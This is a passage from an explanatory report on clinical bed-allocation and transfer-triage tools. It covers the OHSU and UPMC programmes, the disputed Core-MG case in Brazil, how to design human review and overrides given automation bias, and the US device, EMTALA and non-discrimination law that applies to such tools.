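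In the survey by Nguyen and Mueller, doctors ranked bed capacity just below the need for specialist care. Some considered a remote consultation instead of a transfer when a patient needed advice rather than a procedure. Fewer than half had been trained in transfer triage. Experience seemed to change what they paid attention to, as 12% of those with more than six years' experience gave the wishes of patients and families high consideration, compared with 4% of newer doctors. The human process that a score would join already varies with who is on duty, although the same variation in the score would alarm a safety reviewer.

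In January 2021, OHSU gave the job to a smaller group. Sixteen hospitalists, each with at least three years' experience of transfer calls, take a five-hour course and then work 14-hour shifts with no ward or teaching duties. Two other doctors share the nights. Each day the hospitalist on duty meets the transfer centre's staff to decide the order of the waiting list, and joins two more meetings about capacity. *The Hospitalist* warns that nobody at a busy centre can triage well while also looking after patients.

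Merkel, Hendricks and colleagues, in *The Intake Hospitalist*, report large improvements:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing an emergency team or intensive care within 24 hours of arrival | 4.6% | 0.87% |
| Transfers with missing records | 15% | 1% |
| Average time from transfer to procedure | 51.3 hours | 35.6 hours |

The group also avoided 49 transfers in six months by arranging remote advice or a quick outpatient appointment. These are before-and-after figures from a period when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital. The first row counts only patients who arrived, so turning away risky or unsuitable transfers would improve that figure even if those patients did badly elsewhere. Still, a hospital considering a transfer score should compare it with what a trained person with protected time can do.

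Most doctors seem willing to work with written rules. Stefanko and colleagues interviewed 16 doctors, and 13 favoured statewide guidance on transferring patients who are probably dying, though many wanted it to leave room for judgment.

### UPMC's transfer mortality score

*SafeNET* (Altieri Dunn, Bellon and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool at UPMC, a large hospital group based in Pittsburgh, that estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital when staff request a transfer. Many transferred patients arrive without anyone having discussed their goals of care, meaning what they want treatment to achieve and what they would rather avoid. A high score is meant to make staff pause and have that conversation, preferably before a transfer takes a dying patient far from home.

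The researchers trained the model on 20,985 patients transferred to UPMC hospitals, 9.2% of whom died there. The final version uses 14 items, including age, blood pressure, how well the patient manages daily activities and whether the patient is on a ventilator. In a pilot from December 2018 to June 2019, nurses at three hospitals called the transfer centre, filled in a web form while waiting for a bed, and gave the score to the agent. The form took about four and a half minutes to fill in. The pilot excluded patients with heart attacks and women in labour to avoid disrupting their existing transfer routes.

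Nurses completed a score for 429 of 679 transfers, and the researchers could link 275 of these to the patient's outcome. They set the threshold for high risk at a 20% chance of dying in hospital. Of the 31 patients above the threshold, 14 died and 17 survived. Another 11 patients died with scores below it. The score is useful as a reason to start a conversation, because talking to a patient who goes on to survive does little harm. If it had been used as grounds for refusing a transfer, it would have counted against the 17 patients who survived.

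Only 36% of the scores had all 14 items. The model calculates a score from whatever is available, which Altieri Dunn and colleagues consider a strength, but items may be missing for different reasons in the training data and at the bedside. In the training data, doctors had measured albumin, a blood protein, in 85% of the patients who died in hospital and 65% of those who survived, probably because they order more tests for sicker patients. The model could therefore have learned to associate a missing albumin result with survival. At the bedside, a nurse may leave albumin blank because the result is not back yet. Scores with missing items should be marked as incomplete when they are sent to the doctors.

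UPMC (2021) said SafeNET needed more work before wide use, and that pilot studies were using it to start discussions between clinicians and to arrange palliative care by video. The video service has since grown to cover nine UPMC hospitals, according to Reid's *Personalized Care, Wherever You Are*. It is unclear what happened to SafeNET itself. *Rethinking Admissions* (Heasley, Doughty and colleagues, 2025) lists "transfer considerations" among the earlier strategies that had not worked at UPMC's main Pittsburgh hospitals, but neither source mentions SafeNET by name.

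Those hospitals now begin the conversation on arrival. In June 2023 they created a status called Observation Pending Goals of Care for critically ill patients whose wishes and chances of survival are unknown. Heasley and colleagues report that inpatient mortality after cardiac arrest then fell from 82.9% to 29.2%. But patients in the new status do not count as inpatients, and with them included, the rate was 70.0%. About three-quarters of the fall seems to come from a change in who is counted. The status may well help families, but these mortality figures are a poor measure of that benefit.

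*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) reports a small trial of a similar prompt at Indiana University. Hospitalists received a message on the second day after a transfer if a model had put the patient at high risk of dying. They agreed about the risk for all 42 patients but planned a conversation or a palliative consultation for only nine, compared with four of 42 in an earlier group without the alert. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives about 0.13, which is weak evidence of a difference. The alert also came too late to affect the transfer itself.

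### Specifying the path

Ontario's life-or-limb policy is a good model for an escalation path, though it doesn't involve AI. The referring doctor declares a possible life-or-limb case to CritiCall Ontario, the province's transfer centre, which pages a specialist at the nearest suitable hospital. The specialist must reply within ten minutes, and gives advice on treating the patient whether or not they confirm the case. If they confirm it, the hospital must take the patient even if it has no free bed. If they don't, the referring doctor can ask for a second opinion. If the decision stalls, CritiCall's medical director makes it. Ontario Health's *Care Continuum Pathway* shows the main steps and deadlines on one page.

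A hospital should record the same information for each type of recommendation. The deadlines below are examples, except for the ten minutes for life-or-limb cases, which is Ontario's deadline.

| | Flagged ward bed | Intensive-care request | Transfer between hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Bed manager, after speaking to the nurse in charge | Intensive-care doctor on call | Triage doctor at the accepting hospital |
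| Deadline | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes for life or limb, otherwise 1 hour |
| Backup | Senior manager on duty | Second intensive-care doctor | Medical director on call |
| What happens to the patient meanwhile | She stays where she is, isolated if her infection status is unknown | The ward team treats her, and the request stays open | The referring team treats her with advice by phone or video |

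If the reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline, the case should go to the backup reviewer automatically. The tool's recommendation should not take effect just because nobody answered, since the nights when nobody answers are likely to be the busiest. While a review is pending, the tool must not stop a doctor from arranging the bed or transfer by phone.

Each role also needs a phone number that someone answers day and night. Ontario requires receiving hospitals to have an administrator on call at all hours for cases that go wrong. A hospital can test its escalation process by sending a mock case through it on a weekend night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can approve it.

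## Giving reviewers the authority, time and information to overrule the tool

A case can reach a reviewer within ten minutes and still go wrong if the reviewer has no power to change the outcome. In June 2026 Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, aged 32, died in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais after a reported five-day wait for intensive care. Her family says the state's new bed-regulation system, Core-MG, scored her too low and that her doctors could not raise the score. The state health department rejects this account.

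### The death of Rebeca Molina

When a hospital in Brazil's public health service cannot treat a patient, it asks a regulation centre to find a bed elsewhere. Regulating doctors at the centre decide which patients to transfer first and where to send them. Minas Gerais used software called SUSFácil for these requests from 2006 until 19 May 2026, when it switched to Core-MG.

The Brazilian television programme MG1 broke the story, which the Polish technology site Spider's Web retells in *Algorytm uznał, że pacjentka nie potrzebuje OIOM-u. Pięć dni później zmarła* (2026). Molina sought treatment for gallstones on 2 June. She began to lose feeling in her hands and legs, then needed a breathing tube. She also had a haemorrhage. Her family went to court to speed up a transfer. On 6 June a place became available in Oliveira, about 300 km from her hospital in São João Nepomuceno. A private plane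 took her there, and she died a few hours after arriving. The death certificate gives septic shock as the cause, and doctors had also considered botulism, a rare paralysing illness.

Molina's twin sister, a lawyer, told MG1 that Molina should have scored 10 but that the system "accepted" only 6.8, so patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 went ahead of her. The sister said the score could not go up even though staff kept entering new test results.

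| Question | The family's account | The state's reply | Established fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was her score too low? | She had 6.8 and should have had 10 | Core did not change the medical criteria | None; the state's reported reply does not mention her score |
| Could doctors raise it? | The doctors treating her could not | More than 200 doctors oversee the assessments | None about her case |
| Why did she wait? | Patients with higher scores went first | Staff searched other regions and private hospitals, and a bed has to suit the patient | A place came up on 6 June, about 300 km away |

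The family and the state may both be right about who could change the score, because the family means the doctors at Molina's bedside and the state means the regulating doctors, who work from what the hospital has entered. Before Core, the state health department's rules gave regulating doctors authority over access to beds, guided by protocols and risk classification (SES-MG, 2023). If that is still so, a regulating doctor who had never seen Molina could have moved her up the list.

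Whether a higher score would have helped depends on how many suitable beds were available. Suppose eight patients are ahead of her for the same type of bed, four such beds come free each day, and two new patients a day enter the list above her. The number ahead falls by two a day, so she waits about four days. At the top of the list, she would wait about six hours. But if no hospital had a bed that could take her, even a score of 10 would not have got her one. An inquiry could settle this by listing every suitable bed that staff allocated between 2 and 6 June, with the score and condition of the patient who got it. It would then have to ask whether an earlier bed would have saved her, which is a harder, medical question.

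### How Core-MG sets priorities

Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* and much of the Brazilian coverage treat Core as an AI system, but the state's own descriptions don't make clear which part uses AI. In *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, published by the state's news agency, Agência Minas, in October 2025, the health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, says AI will speed up the filtering and cross-checking of data to find a suitable bed, which describes a search tool. In March 2026 he said that AI organises information and does not replace the doctor, according to the agency's *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*.

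*Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, published by Agência Minas a month after the launch, gives the clearest account of the score. Hospitals fill in mandatory fields, and the system uses these and care protocols to produce "priority indicators" and a first classification of the case. According to the article, regulating doctors then reassess every request. None of these announcements gives a formula, so the score could come from a fixed points table, a trained model or both.

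The laboratory that built Core, at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, had earlier built a system called RegulaRN for its own state. Veras's doctoral thesis describes how RegulaRN used a unified priority protocol as an objective criterion for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. This makes it plausible that Core also uses fixed rules, but does not prove it. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models on RegulaRN's records.

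A doctor reviewing a score from a points table can add up the points and see why a patient has 6.8. With a trained model, the doctor can change an input and see how the score changes, but may not find the reason. Neither score can reflect information that the form has no field for. For example, a patient with spreading paralysis can have normal oxygen readings until her breathing muscles fail. If the form has a field for oxygen but not for paralysis, her score may not rise as the paralysis spreads, even if staff keep entering new results.

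The state also says in Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* that Core provides a bed map updated three times a day. If the updates are evenly spaced, the map can be up to eight hours old, so a doctor has to phone the hospital before relying on a bed it lists as free. The announcement also describes continuous capacity monitoring and an active search for beds, which may make up for some of the delay between updates.

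### Court rulings, complaints and the state's figures

Prosecutors had challenged Core before Molina fell ill, arguing that the state had switched systems too abruptly and that staff could not automatically migrate the data already in SUSFácil, according to the newspaper Estado de Minas (2026). On 22 May a judge ordered the state to suspend Core and restore SUSFácil, citing the principles of efficiency and continuity in public services. The president of the state's court of justice then lifted the order. *Prefeitura cobra Estado após mudança em sistema de regulação provocar superlotação* (2026) reports that the president found no concrete proof of a general collapse in care and thought that switching back could cause more instability. Both rulings concerned the changeover, not the score or doctors' power to change it.

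The city of Juiz de Fora also sued over the changeover, on 9 June. In *Requerimento 004032/2026* (Câmara Municipal de Juiz de Fora, 2026), a councillor asked for a public hearing and cited news reports linking Core to the death of an unnamed patient from Mar de Espanha.

At a state legislature hearing on 1 July, Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor in the state capital, said regulating doctors had no part in developing Core and too little training before the launch. He said Core had sent patients to hospitals that could not treat them. Prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes said Core's information on which procedures each hospital could perform was inconsistent. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), which covers the hearing, reports no official finding on Molina's death.

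The deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She also acknowledged that staff with only secondary education had at times done work related to regulation, though she said this was not the department's current model. The state's main defence is that doctors reassess every request, and that assurance is weaker if other staff have sometimes done part of the work.

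Preparation seems to have been short. In October 2025, seven months before the statewide launch, the project was still gathering its technical requirements. The state health council had wanted to start in regions with less demand. The state says it tested the model first, but Bella Gonçalves, the legislator who called the hearing, said the state had presented no tests showing that the system was safe.

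The state says that in Core's first month, average waits fell and deaths were 36% lower than in the same period a year earlier, even though daily requests rose from about 2,500 to 4,500. This may be a real improvement, but the state's announcement did not include the number of deaths or specify which patients were counted, and the two systems may record deaths differently. Pontes said prosecutors could not get figures such as the number of patients who died while waiting for a bed, the figure most relevant to this dispute.

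The state's other figures can be used to estimate roughly how much time a reviewer has. If 200 regulating doctors each work 36 hours a week, they provide about 1,030 hours a day. Divided among 4,500 requests, that is just under 14 minutes each. The doctors also have to phone hospitals and reassess patients who have been waiting for days. If each request has to be reviewed twice, each review gets about seven minutes. The 36-hour week is an assumption, but a hospital can do the same calculation with its own rota before it promises that a doctor will review everything.

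### What a reviewer can add

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not improve on the tool. In the largest direct comparison, at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, Nover and colleagues (2025, *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*) asked more than 500 emergency nurses to predict at triage whether each patient would be admitted. They compared the nurses' predictions with those of a model trained on over a million past visits. Across nearly 50,000 visits in two months, the model was somewhat more accurate than the nurses, and combining the two sets of predictions did not significantly improve on the model alone.

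This result is strong evidence that a hospital forecasting tonight's admissions has little reason to ask nurses to correct each prediction. It is weaker evidence about a priority score, because it concerns predicting what the hospital usually does, whereas a priority score depends on whether a particular patient can safely wait until morning. A nurse at the bedside may be better placed to judge that. Averaging over 50,000 visits also obscures the few in which the record was wrong and the nurse could see the error.

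A doctor who has only the record seems to have little advantage over the tool. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department*, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the notes on pairs of patients in San Francisco and asked which patient was more urgent. An answer was correct if it matched the urgency levels that triage staff had assigned after seeing the patients. GPT-4 was correct in 89% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 of those pairs, a doctor who read the notes got 86% right and GPT-4 got 88%. Newer models would probably do better. Having a second person read the same record the tool used is therefore a poor form of review. The reviewer needs new information, which usually means phoning the ward or seeing the patient.

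Overrides can also make things worse, because people sometimes change recommendations that were right. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if

*p × c > (1 − p) × f*

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those, review fixes 30 errors in every 1,000 cases. To reduce errors overall, the reviewer must wrongly change fewer than 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3%. Few people are that careful on a busy night. If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, of which 20% are wrong, the limit rises to 15% at the same correction rate. This is another reason to choose carefully which cases go to a person.

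The formula counts all errors equally, which is wrong for priority scores. Suppose that leaving a very sick patient too low on the list does ten times as much harm as raising someone unnecessarily. If 5% of scores are too low, a reviewer who corrects 60% of them could wrongly raise up to about 32% of the other patients before doing more harm than good. The real limit would be lower, because each unnecessary raise makes other patients wait longer. Even so, it should be easier to raise a patient's priority than to lower it.

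### What happens when the tool is wrong

The calculation above assumed that a reviewer corrects 60% of errors. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this may be optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

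Training in AI does not seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All of them worked through six written cases with a language model's advice available. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other doctors.

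Explanations also help less than one might hope. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of sudden breathing failure. Without AI, they made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by about three percentage points. A model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased model these were often plainly irrelevant, which should have been a warning, but accuracy was still nine points lower than without AI.

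These experiments used written cases or stored images, so the participants' mistakes could not hurt anybody. Doctors might take more care with a real patient. But the researchers gave wrong advice far more often than a usable bed tool would, and people probably check less when errors are rare. None of the studies tested bed managers or transfer decisions, so a hospital should measure how its own reviewers perform.

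A hospital can measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations before the tool goes live. Staff prepare realistic cases in which the recommendation is wrong, mix them with ordinary ones in a practice version of the software, and count how many the reviewers catch. Twenty wrong recommendations are too few, because if reviewers catch 12, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

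### Nurses who could not say no

A nurse who notices an error may lack the authority to act on it. In the Associated Press's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, recalls a patient whom the hospital's computer had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis and could be harmed by that much fluid, but the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a safer treatment only because a doctor nearby stepped in.

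Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a similar alert. She believed her patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count, but she took blood for a sepsis test anyway. The patient did not have sepsis. Nurses could depart from the protocol with a doctor's approval, but they risked discipline if they were wrong.

Both nurses' accounts, which concern sepsis alerts, show that a hospital's written policy may allow an override that its staff cannot use. In Hart's case, the person with authority backed the protocol without looking at the patient. In Beebe's, a nurse risked her job by overriding the alert but risked nothing by complying. Such stories reach the press because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often nurses are right when they disagree with software.

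### Designing an override that works

The reviewer's screen should list the facts behind the recommendation, with their times, and the important facts that the tool did not use. A doctor learns more from "Oxygen 2 litres at 08:10; paralysis not considered" than from a bar chart of influential variables. Given Jabbour and colleagues' results, a hospital should not rely on the tool's explanations alone to protect it from a bad model, but a doctor who sees an old timestamp or a missing fact can phone the ward straight away.

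For the most dangerous decisions, reviewers should form their own view before they see the tool's. An intensive-care doctor could speak to the ward, record how soon the patient needs a bed, and only then open the score. The doctor would then notice any disagreement between the two. A doctor who sees the score first may settle on a number close to it, such as 7 after seeing 6.8. Forming a separate view takes longer, so it would suit intensive-care requests and transfers better than routine ward beds.

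An override should change the list as soon as someone makes it. A tool that recalculates every hour could restore the old score at the next update, so the software has to keep the doctor's decision until a doctor changes it or an agreed time for reassessment arrives. The software also has to show the new order on every screen. If a regulating doctor moves a patient up but the receiving hospital still sees the old order, it will prepare for a different patient.

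Hospitals could give different people the power to make different changes, as in this example:

| Change | Who can make it | When it takes effect | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a patient's priority | The doctor treating her | At once | A regulating or triage doctor confirms or reverses it within 10 minutes |
| Lower a patient's priority | A regulating or triage doctor, after speaking to the treating doctor | After the call | A second doctor reviews a weekly sample |
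| Refuse a suggested bed | The bed manager or either ward's nurse in charge | At once | The bed manager corrects the record if it was wrong |

The first row would have addressed the Molina family's main complaint. The patient's doctor could have raised her priority to 10, and a regulating doctor would have had to agree or give a reason for refusing. Because raising her priority would move other patients down the list, the regulating doctor should see who they are and how ill they are.

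Overriding a suggestion should take no more effort than accepting it. If a bed manager can accept with one click but has to fill in eight fields to reject, a tired one will accept. Choosing one of four or five listed reasons takes a few seconds, and the bed manager can add detail after the patient has a bed. Hospital managers should not set targets for how often staff follow the tool, or discipline anyone for a reasonable override that turned out badly. They should investigate a harmful acceptance as they would a harmful override, or staff will learn that agreeing with the tool is safer for them.

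The last requirement is a way to settle cases where the treating doctor and the reviewer still disagree. Ontario does this within the health service, through the second opinion and medical director described earlier. In Minas Gerais, families also use the courts. TJMG's *Nota Técnica 08/2023* (2023), guidance for judges from the state's court of justice, recommends that they, where possible, consider a reasoned medical report or the patient's entry in SUSFácil, and hear from the regulation centre, before ordering an intensive-care transfer. This is sensible advice, but a patient on a ventilator needs an answer sooner than most courts can give one. Going to court is also easier for people who have a lawyer in the family, as Molina did.

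### The case against free overrides

If any doctor can move a patient up, the patients who move up may be those with persistent doctors or influential friends. Fixed criteria protect patients who have nobody to lobby for them. In a 2024 Agência Minas article, an interviewee recalls that doctors or politicians in Minas Gerais used to refer people for transfer who did not always meet clinical criteria, and that regulation came in to give everyone the same chance of a place.

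They also make decisions more consistent. The state says that each of its large regions used to run regulation in its own way and that Core has made the process more uniform. If doctors could override freely, the old differences might return. Scores could also inflate, because a doctor who knows that colleagues are raising their patients to 10 has to do the same or see her own patients fall behind. Once half the list has a 10, the score no longer separates dying patients from stable ones.

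These are good reasons to restrict overrides, but locking the score does not remove the pressure to change it, and people apply some of that pressure through other channels. Molina's family, for example, went to a judge. *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026) reports that, according to Juiz de Fora's health secretary, more than 700 people had recently arrived through a "parallel" route outside the flow the city normally monitored. The city was suing the state at the time, and the new routing of ambulances may explain many of those arrivals. Even so, a hospital can check an override that the software has recorded with a name, a time and a reason, which it cannot do with a favour done by phone.

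A score that reviewers cannot override can also be unfair. Lopes has stressed that much depends on hospitals filling in the fields well. A small hospital with one nurse at night and no laboratory will enter less data than a large one. If the missing entries push its patients down the list, only an override would correct that.

Letting doctors raise a patient's priority score at once, with a quick check by someone at another hospital or the regulation centre, deals with most of the favouritism. The treating doctor can get a patient seen quickly but cannot keep her at the top alone. To limit inflated scores, the hospital or state can compare how often doctors with similar patients raise them. If the usual rate is 10%, a doctor with 50 requests would raise about five. Raising fifteen would be very unlikely by chance, though the doctor might have sicker patients.

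A better test is what happened to the patients. Suppose a doctor raises the scores of 40 patients from about 6 to 9. If these patients go on to need ventilators or drugs to support their blood pressure about as often as patients the tool scored 9, the doctor saw something the tool missed, and the developers should find out what. If they need such treatment no more often than other patients who scored 6, the doctor is probably raising scores too readily. The comparison should use treatments like these rather than admission to intensive care, because a higher score makes admission more likely whether or not the patient needed it.

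## Working out which laws and regulators cover the tool

The law gives reviewers some of their power to overrule a tool, and which laws apply depends on what the tool is for. Medical device regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom would not normally review a forecast of tomorrow's bed demand. A score used to decide who gets the next intensive-care bed is probably a medical device in all three places, and in the EU it may also be a high-risk AI system. US hospitals have further duties under emergency-care and civil-rights law, whether or not the tool is a medical device.

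Several of these rules are changing. The main American disclosure rules for predictive tools end on 28 December 2026, the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, and the British government plans to change which software counts as a medical device.

### Questions that sort the tools

Device law starts from a product's intended purpose, which is mostly what the maker says it is for in labels, instructions and advertising. The same code can be a device or not depending on how the vendor describes it. A hospital can work through these questions in order:

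1. What does the maker say the tool is for? The hospital should get this in writing and compare it with the screen. If a product sold for "capacity planning" shows a risk of death beside each patient's name, the description is wrong.
2. Does the tool give totals, or does it name patients? Totals usually fall outside device law.
3. If it names patients, does it judge how ill they are, or only match needs that staff have already recorded? Judging illness is a medical purpose.
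4. Does it put patients in order? If so, the EU's rules on triage may apply, and the risk of unlawful discrimination is higher.
5. Can a clinician check the reasons in the time available? American device law depends partly on this.
6. Did the developers train the tool on data, or did people write every rule? The EU's AI Act generally leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.
7. Will staff use it for emergency patients or for transfers? If so, American emergency-treatment law limits what the hospital can do with the output.

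The answers differ for three example tools. The first, like the one in London, forecasts how many beds a whole hospital will need. The second, like Kettering's prototype, ranks beds for one patient. The third is trained on past records and ranks patients waiting for intensive care by a score from 0 to 10.

| | Bed forecast | Ranked bed list | Intensive-care score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Excluded as administrative | Probably excluded if it only matches recorded needs | Probably a device |
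| EU device law | Not a device | Usually not a device | A device, probably in one of the two highest risk classes |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Usually not high-risk | High-risk |
| UK device law | Not a device | Usually not a device | Probably a device |

These answers apply the legal texts to invented products, and a small change to a product can change the answer. A vendor should be able to state in writing how it classifies its product and why.

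### Device law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from its authority, including software "intended for administrative support of a health care facility". FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online questionnaire for developers, lists the statute's examples, which include billing, appointment schedules, business analytics, inventory management and admissions.

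The bed forecast clearly fits this description. The bed list probably does too, as long as doctors and nurses decide what the patient needs, such as a side room or oxygen, and the software only looks for a bed that meets those needs. If the software itself estimates whether the patient can safely go to a ward without monitoring, it is performing a clinical function.

A vendor would probably struggle to argue that the intensive-care score is also administrative because it concerns admissions to intensive care. The statute lists "admissions" alongside items such as billing and stock control, and courts often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. The argument would be even harder to make if the vendor advertised the score as a way to find the sickest patients.

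The score could still fall outside device law under a separate exclusion for clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To qualify, it must meet all four criteria that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quote from FDA's guidance.

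| What the software must do | How an intensive-care score could fail |
|---|---|
| Leave medical images, and signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment, alone | It analyses heart rhythm directly from a bedside monitor |
| Display or analyse medical information | It would rarely fail this part |
| Support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | It sends the ranking to a bed manager who is not a health professional |
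| Let that professional review the basis, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation | It shows 6.8 and nothing else |

The first part can discourage good design. A good score accounts for how fast a patient is getting worse, but FDA has treated repeated measurements from monitoring equipment as a "pattern", which this exclusion does not allow. Adding a live trend from the monitor could turn an unregulated score into a device. A vendor might leave the trend out to avoid review, so a hospital should ask why a score uses only single readings.

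Software that fails the test is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. A score that predicts which patients will deteriorate has one. For example, AgileMD's eCART estimates a ward patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care, and FDA cleared it as a device in 2024.

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the test on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). According to Covington, critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions that Congress had not written. One was that software should give a list of options instead of a single recommendation. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test.

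This change is unlikely to help the intensive-care score, because several patients could reasonably go first and the decision is urgent. FDA has long regarded time-critical decisions as a problem for this exclusion, since a doctor with a few minutes may have to trust the output without reading the explanation that would otherwise help the vendor's case.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA issued the new version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, although it does not specifically mention AI. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the new version as a clarification of the agency's thinking. Guidance does not bind courts or FDA itself, so FDA could later read the same statute more strictly.

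### Emergency treatment and transfers in the United States

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) requires hospitals that have an emergency department and take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to examine anyone who comes to that department asking for care. If the patient has an emergency condition, the hospital must stabilise it or arrange a proper transfer. The law makes no exception for decisions that come from software.

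Before an unstable patient is transferred, either the patient must request the transfer in writing after hearing the risks, or a doctor must certify that the expected medical benefits outweigh the added risks. If no doctor is physically present in the emergency department, another qualified clinician can sign the certificate after consulting a doctor, who must countersign it later. The certificate must summarise the risks and benefits. A transfer tool can fill in details such as the patient's name and blood pressure, but it cannot sign the certificate, and a numerical transfer score does not count as a summary of the risks and benefits.

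The first hospital must also treat the patient within its abilities until she leaves, send the available records, and use suitable staff and equipment for the journey. The receiving hospital must have space and qualified staff and must have agreed to take her. A tool that books an ambulance before the receiving hospital agrees would put its user in breach of that last requirement.

A hospital with specialised facilities, such as a burn unit, may not refuse an appropriate transfer of a patient who needs those facilities if it has the capacity to treat her. Federal regulations define capacity by the number and availability of staff, beds and equipment, and by the hospital's past practice of taking patients beyond its occupancy limits.

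A bed state alone doesn't show whether a hospital has capacity for another patient. Suppose an intensive-care unit has 20 staffed beds, but on 30 days last year the hospital looked after 22 patients by calling in nurses and using recovery beds. A tool that reports "no capacity" at 20 patients is using the wrong limit, because the hospital has shown that it can treat 22. The tool should instead report to the accepting doctor that the unit is at its usual limit, and the doctor should find out whether the hospital can take the same extra measures again. The academic centre in the rural state would need this kind of evidence for any refusals that EMTALA covered.

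EMTALA's transfer duties generally end when a hospital admits the patient as an inpatient in good faith. They would apply to the woman with the infected heart valve if doctors found the infection while she was still an emergency patient. By her third day as an inpatient, neither these duties nor the heart centre's duty to accept her applies, although she needs surgery just as much. The duties continue for patients under observation because they are outpatients.

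A transfer tool therefore needs the correct admission status. If a clerk enters the admission two hours early, the software could treat an EMTALA request as an ordinary one and rank it lower. The tool should show the status and when somebody recorded it, and let the doctor on the phone correct the status. Insurance is best left out of the tool's inputs, because a hospital must not delay examination or emergency treatment to ask how a patient will pay.

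### Discrimination and disclosure in the United States

The Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decision-making, including paper flowcharts and neural networks. The department's explanation of the rule includes flowcharts that hospitals use for triage when resources are short, so the rule very probably covers an intensive-care score too.

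Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban these inputs. SafeNET, for example, uses age to estimate the risk of death, which can be medically reasonable. But a hospital that used the same estimate to refuse transfers would have to explain why older patients were being denied places.

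The rule probably doesn't cover a whole-hospital forecast, because the forecast supports staffing and planning. It is less clear whether the rule covers the ranked bed list, which may use a patient's sex to find a bed in a single-sex bay and affects how soon the patient reaches a suitable ward. If men's bays fill first and men then wait longer, the hospital should at least know about the difference in waiting times.

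Checking a tool's inputs for protected characteristics will not find every problem. Suppose nurses enter fewer observations for patients who need an interpreter, and the score treats missing observations as normal. Among patients who needed a ventilator within a day, the tool might have ranked 80 of 100 English speakers near the top of the list, but only 30 of 50 patients who needed an interpreter. It would have missed 20% of the first group and 40% of the second without using language or national origin as an input. A hospital can find this difference only by comparing outcomes between groups.

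In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the gender identity parts of the 2024 rule, but not the section on decision support tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) still advises developers of predictive tools to check their duties under non-discrimination law.

The department said that, when judging whether a hospital had made reasonable efforts, it would consider what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. A separate rule has required developers to supply much of that information, but that requirement is about to be removed.

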